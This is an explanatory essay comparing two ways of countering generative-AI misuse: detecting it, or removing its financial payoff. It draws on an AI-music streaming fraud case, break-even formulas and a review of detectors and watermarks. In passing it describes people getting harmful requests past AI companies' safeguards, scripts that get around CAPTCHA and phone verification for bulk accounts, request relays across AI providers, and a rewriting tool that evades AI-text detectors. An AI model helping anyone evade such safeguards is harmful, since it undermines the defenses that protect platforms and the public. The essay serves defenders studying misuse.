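# Detecting AI misuse versus removing its payoff

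## What is the difference between detecting misuse and removing its payoff?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. Misuse is deliberately using it for a harmful end. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines the term in almost those words, and *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adds attacks on the AI systems themselves. Both definitions exclude accidents. If a chatbot invents a drug dose and a patient believes it, the chatbot has malfunctioned, possibly seriously, but nobody has misused it.

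Much misuse is done for money. Marchal and colleagues gathered 191 cases from media reports between January 2023 and March 2024. They classed about 21% as attempts to earn money from products and services, and another 18% as scams and fraud. These shares are rough because the press favors dramatic cases. Few of the cases took much skill. For example, people mass-produced low-quality books and articles for sites like Amazon, or sold nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

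A platform that detects misuse identifies abusive content, requests or accounts by their features, then blocks, labels or bans them. A platform can also remove the payoff by making abuse unprofitable, either by lowering what it earns or by raising what it costs. For example, a spam filter detects misuse, while a one-cent charge on every email would remove the payoff and deter bulk senders without anyone examining their messages.

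The payoff matters because it determines how many people attempt misuse. According to *Spam and Online Fraud*, a chapter of a textbook on platform safety, the number of people attempting a type of abuse rises by orders of magnitude once they can make money from it. In three months of 2024, Facebook removed 730 million pieces of spam, compared with 10.5 million pieces of terrorist content. The chapter attributes the problem to messages being free to send but taking up the storage and attention of everyone who receives them. In 1994, two immigration lawyers advertised on nearly every discussion group of Usenet, an early internet forum. One of them later estimated that the ads brought in $100,000 to $200,000 and cost almost nothing to post.

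### One operator, from song to royalty

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, ran a scheme that makes the options easy to compare. Music streaming services divide part of their revenue among rights holders in proportion to plays, so each play is worth a fraction of a cent. Anyone who fakes plays gets a larger share of that money, and other musicians get less.

According to the indictment in *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (US Department of Justice, 2024), Smith bought email addresses in bulk and used them to open listener accounts under invented names. He ran the accounts on rented cloud computers, where software played his own songs around the clock. In October 2017 he emailed himself a calculation that his 1,040 accounts, each playing about 636 songs a day, produced 661,440 daily plays. At half a cent per play, that would bring in $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million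 a year.

He needed more songs. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote to a partner in 2019. From 2018 the head of an AI music company supplied him with thousands of tracks a week, and eventually with hundreds of thousands. If 661,440 daily plays are spread over 10,000 songs, each song gets only about 66, which doesn't look suspicious. So AI mainly helped hide the fraud, while bots generated the plays that earned the money.

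Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026, and in October a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years, Cooke (2026) reported in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*. The indictment put his royalties at more than $10 million, but after the sentencing, Compton (2026), citing prosecutors, reported more than $8 million in *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*.

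A platform could first try to stop Smith at upload by running a classifier, a program that scores each file for signs of AI generation or known abuse, and blocking files that score too high. But making a song with AI is not fraud, and the plays that made Smith's scheme fraudulent had not happened yet. The songs also kept improving, and in August 2020 the supplier told Smith that their quality was ten to twenty times better and that they could now include vocals. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the same problem with text, where language models help defenders but also let abusers produce unique, personalized material in bulk.

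A ban follows successful detection. The abuser loses an account and the effort that went into it, but can then open another. In October 2018 a distributor, a company that passes musicians' work on to streaming services, told Smith that it planned to remove his releases because several services had reported abuse. By March 2019 he was working with a different distributor.

Demonetization means that a platform refuses to pay for certain content or accounts, though it may keep hosting them. The songs can stay up and the bots can keep playing them, but no royalties arrive, and the money already spent on accounts is lost. The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), a nonprofit that collects one type of songwriter royalty from streaming services in the US, halted its payments to Smith in March and April 2023. Other organizations handle the other royalties on the same plays, so the MLC could stop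 only its own payments. A payment intervention would close the bank or card accounts through which an abusive business collects money.

An upload fee rises with the number of songs. At a dollar each, a band would pay $10 for a ten-track album. Smith, who asked for another 10,000 AI songs in June 2019, would have paid $10,000 for that batch. He put his takings at about $110,000 a month at the time, so the fee would have reduced his profit without stopping him. But he needed so many songs only because the services were watching for suspicious totals on any single one, so their detection would have increased the amount he paid in fees.

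A rate limit, such as a daily cap, restricts how much one account may send, upload or request in a given time. Each of Smith's bot accounts earned about $3.18 a day. Suppose the service counted no more than 200 plays a day from any account, which is roughly ten hours of three-minute songs. Each account would then earn $1 a day, and Smith would need about three times as many accounts for the same income. How much this would reduce his profit depends on what each account costs him.

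An identity check raises that cost. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to verify who its customers are before serving them. Smith told a helper who was opening accounts to make up names and addresses and to make sure everybody was over 18. He also gave a debit-card provider dozens of fake names, claiming they belonged to his employees. If either business had insisted on documents, he would also have had to pay for forged papers or for the use of real people's documents.

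### Sorting the measures

Anderljung and Hazell arrange measures against misuse along a "Misuse Chain". Some change what a would-be abuser is able to do, some limit the harm once misuse has happened, and some respond afterwards, for instance with punishment. This order is useful for deciding when to intervene, but less so for analysing profit, because content filters, identity checks and small account fees all fall in the first stage even though they affect an abuser's profit in quite different ways. For that, it is better to sort measures by what they change and whom they apply to. Targeted measures apply only to those identified as abusers, while blanket measures apply to everyone.

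| Measure | What it mainly changes | Targeted or blanket |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that blocks uploads | Volume that gets through | Targeted |
| Account ban | Cost of an account, since the abuser needs a new one | Targeted |
| Refusal of royalties to flagged accounts | Earnings | Targeted |
| Closing the abuser's payment accounts | Earnings | Targeted |
| Upload fee | Cost per attempt | Blanket |
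| Daily cap | Volume per account | Blanket |
| Identity check at sign-up | Cost of an account | Blanket |

The line between detecting misuse and removing its payoff is not sharp. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, but it stops very few determined abusers because they can pay people to solve it. It does make abuse slightly more expensive. Thomas, Huang and colleagues collected prices of around $1 to $2 per thousand CAPTCHAs in *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, a 2015 survey of research on the criminal economy online. They conclude that technical protections against bulk sign-ups are really financial barriers.

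### Refusing to pay means knowing whom to refuse

The table also doesn't show that withholding royalties from a fraudster depends on first identifying the fraudster. By the MLC's account, which Music Business Worldwide quoted after the guilty plea, it first identified the fraud, then challenged Smith and his representatives, and kept the royalties from going astray. Targeted demonetization is therefore a form of detection with a different penalty, and fraudsters the detector misses still get paid.

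Click fraud, the older scheme most like fake streaming, works the same way. A fraudster signs up with an advertising network as a publisher, shows its ads on a website and has bots click on them. The network doesn't pay the publisher for clicks it judges fraudulent. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers placed decoy ads with several networks. About 22% of the clicks were synthetic, and the networks' systems missed 10% to 25% of those.

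Smith's case has a similar gap. In the spring of 2019, he complained that one streaming service had taken down his music and withheld money. That June, he reported making $110,000 a month. The service's refusal to pay evidently affected little beyond the albums it had caught.

Even so, changing the penalty has some advantages. Whoever pays the royalties can review a whole period of plays before deciding, while an upload filter has to judge a song before it has any history. Mistakes are also easier to undo, because the song stays available and the royalties can be paid later. And a platform can decline to pay for content its rules don't prohibit. This matters particularly for generative AI, because Marchal and colleagues found that some of the newer misuse, including mass-produced content, does not clearly break any terms of service.

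Blanket measures don't depend on detecting misuse. A platform that charges a dollar per upload needs only a way to take payment and doesn't have to judge the uploader. Some rules on earnings work the same way. A service that paid nothing on songs below a certain number of plays would only have to count plays, though the rule would hurt many obscure musicians as well as anyone who spreads plays thinly across many songs. Refusing to pay for any AI-made music would still require someone to identify which songs AI made.

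The weakness of prices, caps and identity checks is that they leave the reward unchanged. Every fake play that gets through still earns half a cent, so an abuser who finds cheaper accounts can profit again. Smith was already paying a blanket price, because his bots had paid subscriptions. He bought family plans, which cost less per user, and paid for them out of his royalties, moving $1.3 million onto the accounts' debit cards between about 2020 and 2023.

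### Profit centers and support centers

Thomas and colleagues distinguish two kinds of abusive activity by where their money comes from. Profit centers bring money into the criminal economy from victims or institutions outside it, while support centers sell tools, accounts or labor to other abusers.

One example is a spammer who sells fake designer handbags on Twitter. The spammer buys Twitter accounts from a specialist, who has already paid for internet addresses to hide behind, workers to solve CAPTCHAs and others to get past phone verification. More people supply the website and process the card payments. A dozen parties may take a cut, but all the money comes from shoppers who buy the handbags. If one supplier disappears, the spammer looks for another and perhaps pays more, whereas if shoppers' payments stop, all the suppliers eventually have no customers.

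In Smith's scheme, the royalty pool was the profit center, and the sellers of bulk email accounts were a support center. Before he found the AI songs, he had tried to run a support center himself, selling fake plays to other musicians for a fee or a share of their royalties.

The scheme does not fit the distinction neatly in one respect, though. Thomas and colleagues reserve the term "support center" for services with no credible lawful use, but much of what Smith relied on was ordinary, including cloud computers, private network connections and company debit cards. A music generator is ordinary too, regardless of what this supplier knew. Cutting off a seller of fake accounts harms few honest people, but restricting a general-purpose AI model harms many. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and they accept that limiting what a model can do may reduce legitimate use more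 than misuse.

### Displacement and false positives

Displacement, the movement of abuse to another place, method or victim after one route closes, can make either approach look better than it is. Thomas and colleagues take the idea from criminology and expect some displacement after any intervention. Smith moved to a new distributor, which was a change of place, and later changed his method by turning to AI songs. According to an email from December 2018, he needed a huge number of songs quickly to get around the services' new anti-fraud policies. If a service had counted only suspiciously popular songs, its problem would have appeared to shrink that winter.

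A false positive is a legitimate user or item wrongly treated as abusive. Anderljung and Hazell give a mild example, in which the image generator DALL-E 2 refused a request for Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. With royalties, the stakes are higher and the cases are harder to judge. When services and distributors accused Smith, he demanded proof, complained of slander and said he had hired promotion companies that claimed to be legitimate. He was lying, but an honest musician whose promoter had secretly bought bots would have responded in much the same way.

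Fees and caps apply to everyone and don't require accusing anyone of misuse, so in this strict sense they produce no false positives. But they also burden legitimate users. A school choir that uploads its Christmas concert would pay the same dollar per song as Smith but would have no royalties to cover the fee.

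## When should removing the payoff work better, in theory?

A cap of 200 plays a day would have hurt Smith far more if his accounts had been expensive. Suppose each one had cost him $30 a month. The cap would have cut an account's monthly revenue from about $95, which left $65 in profit, to $30, which would only have covered its cost.

A short formula covers this case and many others. An abuser's profit on one account is

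n[(1 − d)sv − c] − a

Here n is the number of attempts the account makes before the platform closes it or it reaches a cap. An attempt might be a message, an upload or a fake play. The platform catches a share d of the attempts, so a share 1 − d succeed. Each success is worth v, and the abuser collects a share s of that. Every attempt costs c whether it succeeds or not, and a is the black-market price of one usable account.

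Abuse stops paying when this profit falls to zero. At that point (1 − d)sv = c + a/n, so an average attempt earns just enough to cover its own cost and its portion of the account price. Solving for d gives the break-even detection rate, the share of attempts a platform must catch before abuse becomes unprofitable:

d = 1 − (c + a/n)/(sv)

Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*, derive the same condition for cyberattacks, without the account price or the share collected. Attacks on a defended target stop being profitable once the chance of a successful defense exceeds one minus the ratio of the attack's cost to its benefit. In one simulated setting, an attack costs 0.45 and gains 1, so the threshold is 55%. The defense in that setting works 50% of the time, which is below the threshold, and attackers dominate.

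### What cheaper attempts do to the threshold

Spam-like abuse costs far less than 45% of what a success earns. In the table, a success is worth ten cents, a round number chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Share collected (s) | Cost per attempt (c) | Account price (a) | Attempts per account (n) | Break-even detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $0.001 | $0 | Any | 99% |
| All | $0.0001 | $0 | Any | 99.9% |
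| One tenth | $0.0001 | $0 | Any | 99% |
| All | $0.0001 | $0.50 | 100 | 94.9% |
| All | $0.0001 | $0.50 | 20 | 74.9% |
| One tenth | $0.0001 | $0.50 | 100 | 49% |
| One tenth | $0.0001 | $0.50 | 20 | None needed |

In the first row, one message in a hundred has to get through to cover the spammer's costs. If AI makes messages ten times cheaper, one in a thousand is enough. To keep the spammer from making a profit, the filter then has to block 99.9% of messages instead of 99%. That means stopping nine out of every ten messages it used to miss, which are presumably the hardest to detect.

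Cutting the payout to a tenth exactly cancels the effect of the cheaper messages. But withholding 90% of the money reduces a spammer's income by as much as blocking 90% of the messages would, because the terms s and 1 − d multiply each other. Removing the payoff therefore works better only where it is easier than blocking messages. That seems likely when a filter already catches nearly everything it can, and when abusers all collect their money through a few companies.

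It is less likely when those companies must first work out who the abusers are, because s then depends on a second detector. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of abuse together miss only 1%, but if both use the same features, they may miss the same 10%.

The account price makes a bigger difference. At 50 cents per account and 100 attempts, the account adds half a cent to each attempt, which is fifty times the cost of the message. Even if AI made the messages free, the break-even rate would rise only from 94.9% to 95%. A cap of 20 attempts raises the account's contribution to 2.5 cents per attempt, so the cap and the account price reinforce each other. If the abuser also collects only a cent per success, the scheme loses money even without detection.

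All of this assumes that accounts stay expensive. If AI makes it cheaper for sellers to register accounts in bulk, the price of an account falls too.

The formula also treats n and d as separate numbers, although platforms often close an account because they have caught it. If a ban costs the abuser money, a mediocre detector can be enough. Suppose accounts cost 50 cents, each successful message earns ten cents, and the platform bans an account at the first abusive message it catches. The platform then needs to catch only about 17% of abusive messages, because at that rate an abuser gets about five through before the ban, earning just enough to replace the account. If accounts were free, the platform would again need to catch 99.9%.

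However, such a strict rule would harm honest users. If the detector wrongly flags one legitimate message in a thousand, an honest user who sends a thousand messages has a 63% chance of losing their account.

### Crime as a choice

The reasoning behind the formula comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that people commit an offense if they expect more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. On this view offenders need not have unusual motives, since they may simply face different costs and benefits. Becker writes the expected value of an offense as

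pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where p is the probability of conviction, Y the gain from the offense, f the punishment expressed in money, and U the satisfaction the offender gets from a given income. Raising either p or f makes the offense less attractive.

Because abusers could spend their time on other work, the break-even rate is probably often stricter than necessary. Someone who could earn $100 a day honestly has little reason to run a scam that makes a $40 profit a day, so a platform may drive that person out well before the profit reaches zero. The same scam may still attract someone with worse options. Abuse should therefore shrink gradually as a platform raises its defenses, with the people who have the best alternatives leaving first.

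Becker's model also implies that for offenders who are indifferent to risk, only the product of p and f matters. A government could then save on police by catching fewer people and punishing them more harshly. Platforms can't do much of this because their punishments are mild. They can close an account and keep whatever they haven't yet paid out, but prison sentences like Smith's are rare. So platforms are left with raising the chance of being caught and reducing the gain.

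Becker also accepts some crime, because his aim is to minimize the combined harm from offenses and cost of catching and punishing offenders. Fines do well by this measure because somebody receives the money, whereas prison harms the prisoner at public expense. The same logic favors an upload fee, which somebody collects, over a rule that makes every sender waste computing time.

Criminologists have put a looser version of this idea into practice. Clarke (1997), in *Situational Crime Prevention*, describes changing the setting of a particular crime to make the crime harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable. He borrows from Becker but objects that economic models mostly leave out rewards other than money, lump very different crimes together, and treat offenders as careful calculators when many are reckless. He lists sixteen techniques. Evidence-Based Policing's *Refresher* reprints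 a 2003 chart by Clarke and Derek Cornish that expands the list to 25 and adds a fifth aim, reducing provocations.

Several of Clarke's examples literally remove the payoff. Some car radios work in another vehicle only if the thief knows a code, and studies in Australia, Germany and the United States found lower theft rates for cars that had them. Shops attach tags that spill ink on a garment if a shoplifter tampers with them. In the late 1960s, New York and 18 other cities began requiring exact fares on buses and keeping the money in safes, and bus robberies fell dramatically.

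The radios also show how such a measure can fail. Thieves could not always tell which radios had codes, so they went on stealing ones they couldn't use. Manufacturers solved this with a blinking light. Car owners also weakened the protection by leaving their radios on a standard code that thieves knew. In the formula, abuse ends as soon as a fall in s makes profit negative, but in practice abusers have to notice first, and each may need to lose some money before giving up.

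Clarke reports that research generally found little displacement. He argues that there are fewer opportunities for theft than there seem to be, because people guard their homes for much of the day and burglars have room to store only a limited number of stolen video recorders. Spammers don't face these limits, since they can try another platform within minutes and have no goods to store, so Clarke's evidence about burglary may not carry over to the internet.

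### The difficulty of finding victims

So far v has been a fixed ten cents, but in many scams most attempts earn nothing and a few earn a lot. Herley (2012) points out in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that attackers have false positives too, because they spend effort on people who never pay. If a successful attack brings a net gain G and a failed one costs C, attacking everyone is profitable only when the share of people who would pay exceeds C/(G + C). If 1% of people would pay, G must be more than 99 times C.

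Sending the first email takes almost no effort, but corresponding with everyone who answers takes a lot. A believable email would attract many people who later become suspicious, while an absurd one about West African millions puts them off at the start. This explains the paper's title, "Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?" On a website that collects scam emails, Herley found that 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries.

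When potential victims become rarer, such a scammer's successful attacks fall more than proportionally. In one of Herley's examples, a success gains nine times what a failure costs, and the scammer is fairly good at guessing who will pay. When the share of potential victims falls from 10% to 1%, the share of the population successfully attacked drops from 8.18% to 0.34%, about 24-fold. Where victims are already very rare, a tenfold fall in their share can reduce successful attacks about a thousandfold. Herley suggests exploiting this by planting fake victims who waste the scammer's time, which doesn't require blocking messages or intercepting payments.

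A scammer can also run out of money before the scam pays off. At $20 per attempt and one success per thousand attempts, someone who starts with $10,000 has a 60% chance of spending it all without finding a victim. Costs can therefore keep people out of a scam that would be profitable on average.

Cheap AI conversation weakens both of these protections. Suppose a victim is worth $2,000 and it costs $20 in labor to correspond with each person who replies. The scammer breaks even with one paying victim per 100 replies. If a chatbot does the same work for 20 cents, one in 10,000 is enough, and the scammer no longer needs an implausible story to scare off skeptics. Defenders could use the same chatbots to pose as victims, but each conversation would cost the scammer so little that it would take a great many decoys to matter.

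### When abusers respond to detection

The break-even rate is based on a fixed level of detection, but abusers can work harder or change what they produce. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a race in which an attacker and a defender search for the same software flaw. The attacker gives up once the defender finds and repairs flaws fast enough. The required speed rises with the flaw's value to the attacker and falls with the cost of searching. Below that speed, better defense can make the attacker work harder. If repair speed stays constant, the paper's equation implies that the attacker works hardest when the defender finds flaws at a quarter of the rate needed for deterrence. A platform that improves its detection from poor to fair might therefore see more attempts and wrongly conclude that it wasted its money.

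Removing the payoff reduces both the abuser's income and the reward for evading a filter, so the filter may last longer. This is perhaps the best theoretical argument for the approach. Suppose a tool that disguises spam by rewriting it costs $0.0005 per message and lowers the catch rate from 99.9% to 90%. If each success pays ten cents, rewriting brings in about one extra cent per message, roughly twenty times its cost. If each success pays one cent, rewriting brings in about twice its cost, and at a tenth of a cent it is no longer worth doing.

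*LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) studies evasion by writers, most of whom are not abusers in any ordinary sense. In the model, each writer decides how much of a text to have a language model write, then how much to edit the result. A detector measures one feature, such as how often certain typical AI words appear, and penalizes any text that scores above a threshold. Writers know the threshold and weigh the quality of the text against the penalty and the effort of writing and editing.

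The main theorem gives conditions under which introducing a detector makes some writers use AI more, however severe the penalty. For example, suppose an author occasionally uses the word "delve", while an AI uses it constantly but makes slightly better arguments. Without a detector, the author writes alone to avoid the AI's bad style. If a school introduces a detector strict enough to flag the author's own prose too, the author has to edit out the flagged words either way, and may as well start from an AI draft and gain the better arguments.

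This result is in some tension with Becker's argument that a harsher punishment can make up for a low chance of conviction. Here, writers can edit their text until it scores below the threshold. Their chance of a penalty is then zero, so the size of the penalty makes no difference.

The theorem shows only that such writers can exist, not how many there are. The effect also disappears if editing is impossible, or if the detector looks for a feature that improves writing, such as polish. Even then, the detector can lower quality, for instance by leading people to add typos. The feature the detector measures is the only thing that never increases when the detector is introduced.

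Jagadeesan and colleagues compared this last result with computer science abstracts from 2013 to 2025. Among the words whose frequency changed most, many more style words rose and then fell in 2022–2025 than in any earlier three-year window. This would be expected if authors were removing words that sounded like AI, but newer language models may also have stopped using those words, and the data can't separate the two explanations. The theoretical model also makes some strong assumptions. Real writers rarely know exactly where the threshold lies, and editing AI text may not take as much effort as editing one's own.

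### What the formula leaves out

An abuser who can earn $20 a day on a rival service will move there once daily profits on the first platform fall below $20, before they reach zero. Cutting off a payment company that serves abusers on many platforms should cause less of this displacement, unless they can easily find another payment company.

Also, not everyone is after money. Thomas and colleagues mention musicians and other public figures who inflate their popularity with fake views and followers. They report that in 2012 YouTube removed more than 2 billion views from music videos controlled by Sony and Universal. Refusing to pay for the views would not remove the prestige. A propagandist may treat the operation as an expense. In the formula, such a person has a large v that no payment company can withhold, although a high account price still limits what a given budget can buy.

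Small costs also do little to deter rare, valuable attacks. If a single fake call from a "chief executive" could bring in $10,000, adding $50 to the cost of each call lowers the break-even rate only to 99.5%. *Security Without Detection* (2025), which proposes protecting small connected devices by making attackers spend computing power and time rather than by detecting them, acknowledges a similar limit. Its method relies on attackers needing repeated access, so it does not deter one-shot exploits or state actors whose marginal costs are close to zero.

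Finally, the formula leaves out honest users. Cutting s to a tenth for everyone would hurt honest creators as much as spammers, perhaps more if the creators have higher costs. Account prices do less harm to honest users. Someone who keeps one account for ten years hardly notices paying 50 cents for it, while an abuser who goes through an account every 20 messages pays that sum repeatedly. But an identity check that most people would pay 50 cents to avoid may shut out someone with no documents.

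### Predictions

If the theory is right, closing abusers' payment accounts should reduce the volume of abuse even when filters stay the same, and the volume should recover if abusers find new ways to get paid. Better detection that still leaves abuse profitable should mostly change how abuse looks, and may increase the number of attempts. Fees of a few cents should drive out bulk spam but barely affect frauds that earn thousands of dollars per victim.

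Caps should work much better where accounts are expensive than where they are almost free. When an identity check raises the black-market price of accounts, abuse that needs many accounts should fall, then return if the price drops. As AI makes content cheaper to produce, abuse should grow fastest on services that offer free accounts and pay out automatically. Removing the financial payoff should deter people who want influence or revenge much less than people who want money.

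## How well does detecting AI misuse work?

When accounts are free and messages cost almost nothing to send, a filter may have to block 99.9% of spam to make spamming unprofitable. Very few detectors are that good, so abuse may still be very profitable on a platform that catches 95% of it.

A detector's false-positive rate, the share of legitimate items it flags, matters as much as its catch rate, and it is easy to improve either one by worsening the other. For example, a program that flagged everything would catch all misuse but would also flag every legitimate item.

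### Half the flags can be wrong

Suppose a platform receives a million uploads, of which 1% are abusive. Its detector catches 95% of the abusive uploads and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 abusive uploads and 9,900 of the 990,000 legitimate ones, so 51% of its flags are wrong.

The detector isn't a bad one. Legitimate uploads simply outnumber abusive ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces a lot of errors. With the same detector and a million uploads, the result depends heavily on how common abuse is:

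| Share of uploads that are abusive | Abusive uploads caught | Legitimate uploads flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 1% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 51% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 91% |

One odd consequence is that if a detector drives abusers away, its remaining flags become less trustworthy.

The harm from these errors depends on what the platform does after a flag. A platform that deletes every flagged upload removes 9,900 legitimate ones. If moderators first check each flag for two minutes, they need about 650 hours. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would reduce the share of flags that are wrong to 9% if the catch rate stayed at 95%, but a stricter threshold usually lets more abuse through.

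Still, 99% of the legitimate uploads pass without their owners noticing anything. A one-dollar upload fee would have charged all 990,000 of them.

### Inside the AI service

An AI company can examine a request before its model produces any output, which later defenders cannot do. Classifiers score prompts and answers, and if one is flagged, the service may refuse, cut off the answer or refer the account to an analyst. Google counters abuse of its Gemini models with classifiers, protections inside the models and account bans. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also uses probes that check a model's internal computations, rather than the text, for signs of misuse.

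It is often hard to tell from a single request whether someone is misusing AI. A scammer and a person in love might both ask for a translation of an affectionate message, so analysts look at what an account does over time. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes the usual steps. Analysts start with a lead from a detection tool, the company's enforcement staff, an outside partner or public information. They then work out what the user was doing and how, and identify the person or group if the evidence allows. The company bans the accounts and uses the findings to improve its safeguards.

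OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network of ChatGPT users in Cambodia who ran fake dating profiles, sold imaginary investments and posed as police officers collecting fines. They used ChatGPT to translate their conversations with targets and to make images of forged passports, legal notices and trading screens. OpenAI banned the accounts, passed identifying details to other companies and the authorities, and made it harder for the group to return.

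However, OpenAI began investigating only after a tip from the messaging service WhatsApp. By the time of the bans, the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Some conversations mentioned victims who had each lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not verify these losses. So the detection came after harm had begun, although it may have prevented more.

The share of misuse that AI companies catch is hard to measure. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for violating its rules on cyberattacks between March 2025 and March 2026, but calculating the share it caught would also require knowing how many abusers it missed. If bans double, detection may have improved, or abuse may have doubled. A company could estimate how many abusers it misses by having analysts examine a random sample of accounts, or by hiring testers to behave like abusers, much as researchers planted decoy ads to test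 click-fraud systems.

Published cases can't fill the gap either, because companies choose the interesting ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, presents its cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. Large AI companies' own case reports show that determined users still get some harmful requests past the companies' safeguards.

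The cases do show the limits of account investigations. Anthropic disrupted several groups suspected of working with ShinyHunters, which steals data and demands money for not leaking it. The attackers stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks against other organizations. The key belonged to a paying customer, so the account had a history of legitimate use. In another break-in, the attackers went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An investigation that takes days can't interrupt an attack that fast, so only an automatic check has a chance of stopping it inside the AI service.

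Bans also matter less when accounts are easy to replace. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group with links to China that tried to use a public script for opening premium AI accounts. The script is supposed to get past CAPTCHAs and text-message verification, then cancel each subscription immediately. Another group used software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts and spreads requests among them. Google's analysts recommend looking for network data associated with such relay services, which can remain after the accounts change. Verifying identities could also help a company connect the accounts.

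Each AI company sees only what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian influence operation that returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) describes a system that combined leading models with models the attackers hosted themselves. It compared software before and after security updates to work out which flaw each update repaired, then attacked computers that had not yet installed the update. No AI company can read prompts to a model on an attacker's own machine, but the system left noisy traces on the computers it attacked, which defenders there could find.

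### Recognizing AI-made text, images and voices

Platforms usually get a finished text or image without the prompt that produced it, so their detectors have to infer its origin from the content alone.

Some detectors of AI text measure perplexity, which is how hard a passage is for a language model to predict. A perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. AI text tends to score low because language models favor probable words. Zheng (2026), in *Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?*, measured averages of 10.7 for AI-written Chinese passages and 16.5 for human ones. But many people also write predictably, especially in contracts and lab reports. Other detectors are classifiers trained on many human and AI passages.

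Early results were poor. In January 2023 OpenAI released a detector that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. OpenAI withdrew the tool within six months because of its low accuracy.

Some newer detectors are far better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and one free one on human and AI passages of different genres and lengths. The best, from the company Pangram, almost never flagged human text or missed AI text. It was also the only one that could keep false positives at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy. Even so, if 1% of a million texts were AI-made and a detector caught all of them, a 0.5% false-positive rate would mean it also flagged 4,950 human texts, about a third of all its flags.

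Zheng gives a much higher false positive rate of 5% to 12% for mainstream detectors, but doesn't cite a test that produced it. With a 5% false positive rate and the 95% catch rate from the upload example, 84% of flags would be wrong. The individual cases Zheng collects are more convincing. A commercial detector flagged a professor's account of three years of fieldwork as probably AI-written. Commercial detectors also rated a Chinese literary preface from the year 675 as more than 50% AI-generated. Such errors can be serious because students in China can lose their degrees if their theses score above 20%.

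Zheng's own experiment used 1,000 test examples and four detectors. One detector classified every unaltered passage correctly, but this isn't evidence of accuracy, because Zheng had kept only pairs in which that detector had already confidently classified both the human and the AI version. A rewriting program that Zheng built got more than 94% of the AI passages past each detector. The test covered only Chinese text and none of the commercial services, so it doesn't contradict the good results for Pangram, including those against tools sold for disguising AI text.

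Image and voice detectors look for traces of the generating process, such as unnatural textures or sounds. They can do very well on the kind of fakes they were trained on and badly on others. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) is a collection of fakes that people encountered online in 2024, along with genuine material. It includes 1,975 images and 56.5 hours of audio, and its material comes from 88 websites in total.

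One study scored free detectors by the probability that they rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Compared with earlier tests, scores fell by 45% for images and 48% for audio, so a detector that once scored 0.95 on images would drop to about 0.52. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. The scores fell because new generators leave new traces, which a detector can't recognize until it has examples of them. That is still true, although the exact results are probably out of date because generators have changed a lot since 2024.

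After a match, a platform can label the item, recommend it less often or remove it. The music service Deezer runs its own detector for AI songs. But knowing whether AI made an item doesn't establish whether the item is abusive. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts that belonged to a Russian influence operation in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them produce campaign material with it. If people wrote that material, even a perfect AI-text detector would have found nothing on the websites that carried it. The same detector would flag an honest shopkeeper's product description if ChatGPT wrote it.

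### Marking content at the source

Watermarks avoid some of the guesswork by having the generator add a hidden pattern to its text. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software uses a secret rule to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before generating each word, then nudges the model toward the green ones. Readers don't notice, but anyone who knows the rule can detect the pattern by counting the green words.

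If the two parts are equal, 200 words of ordinary text should contain about 100 green ones. The chance of finding 150 or more is below one in a trillion. A platform can therefore choose its false-positive rate in advance, which it can't do reliably with detectors that look for AI style. But about one in 50 ordinary 20-word comments would contain 15 or more green words by chance, so watermarks are of little use for very short texts. Extensive rewriting also weakens the pattern, and people who run an open-weight model can leave the watermark out.

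Provenance records document a file's history. Under C2PA, a standard that Adobe, Microsoft and other companies developed, a camera or image generator attaches a digitally signed record of how it made the file. If someone changes the picture without updating the record, the signature no longer matches. A platform that finds a valid record can show viewers that a picture came from an AI generator, or from a particular newspaper's camera. But a screenshot normally loses the record, and most files never had one, so a platform can infer almost nothing from a missing record.

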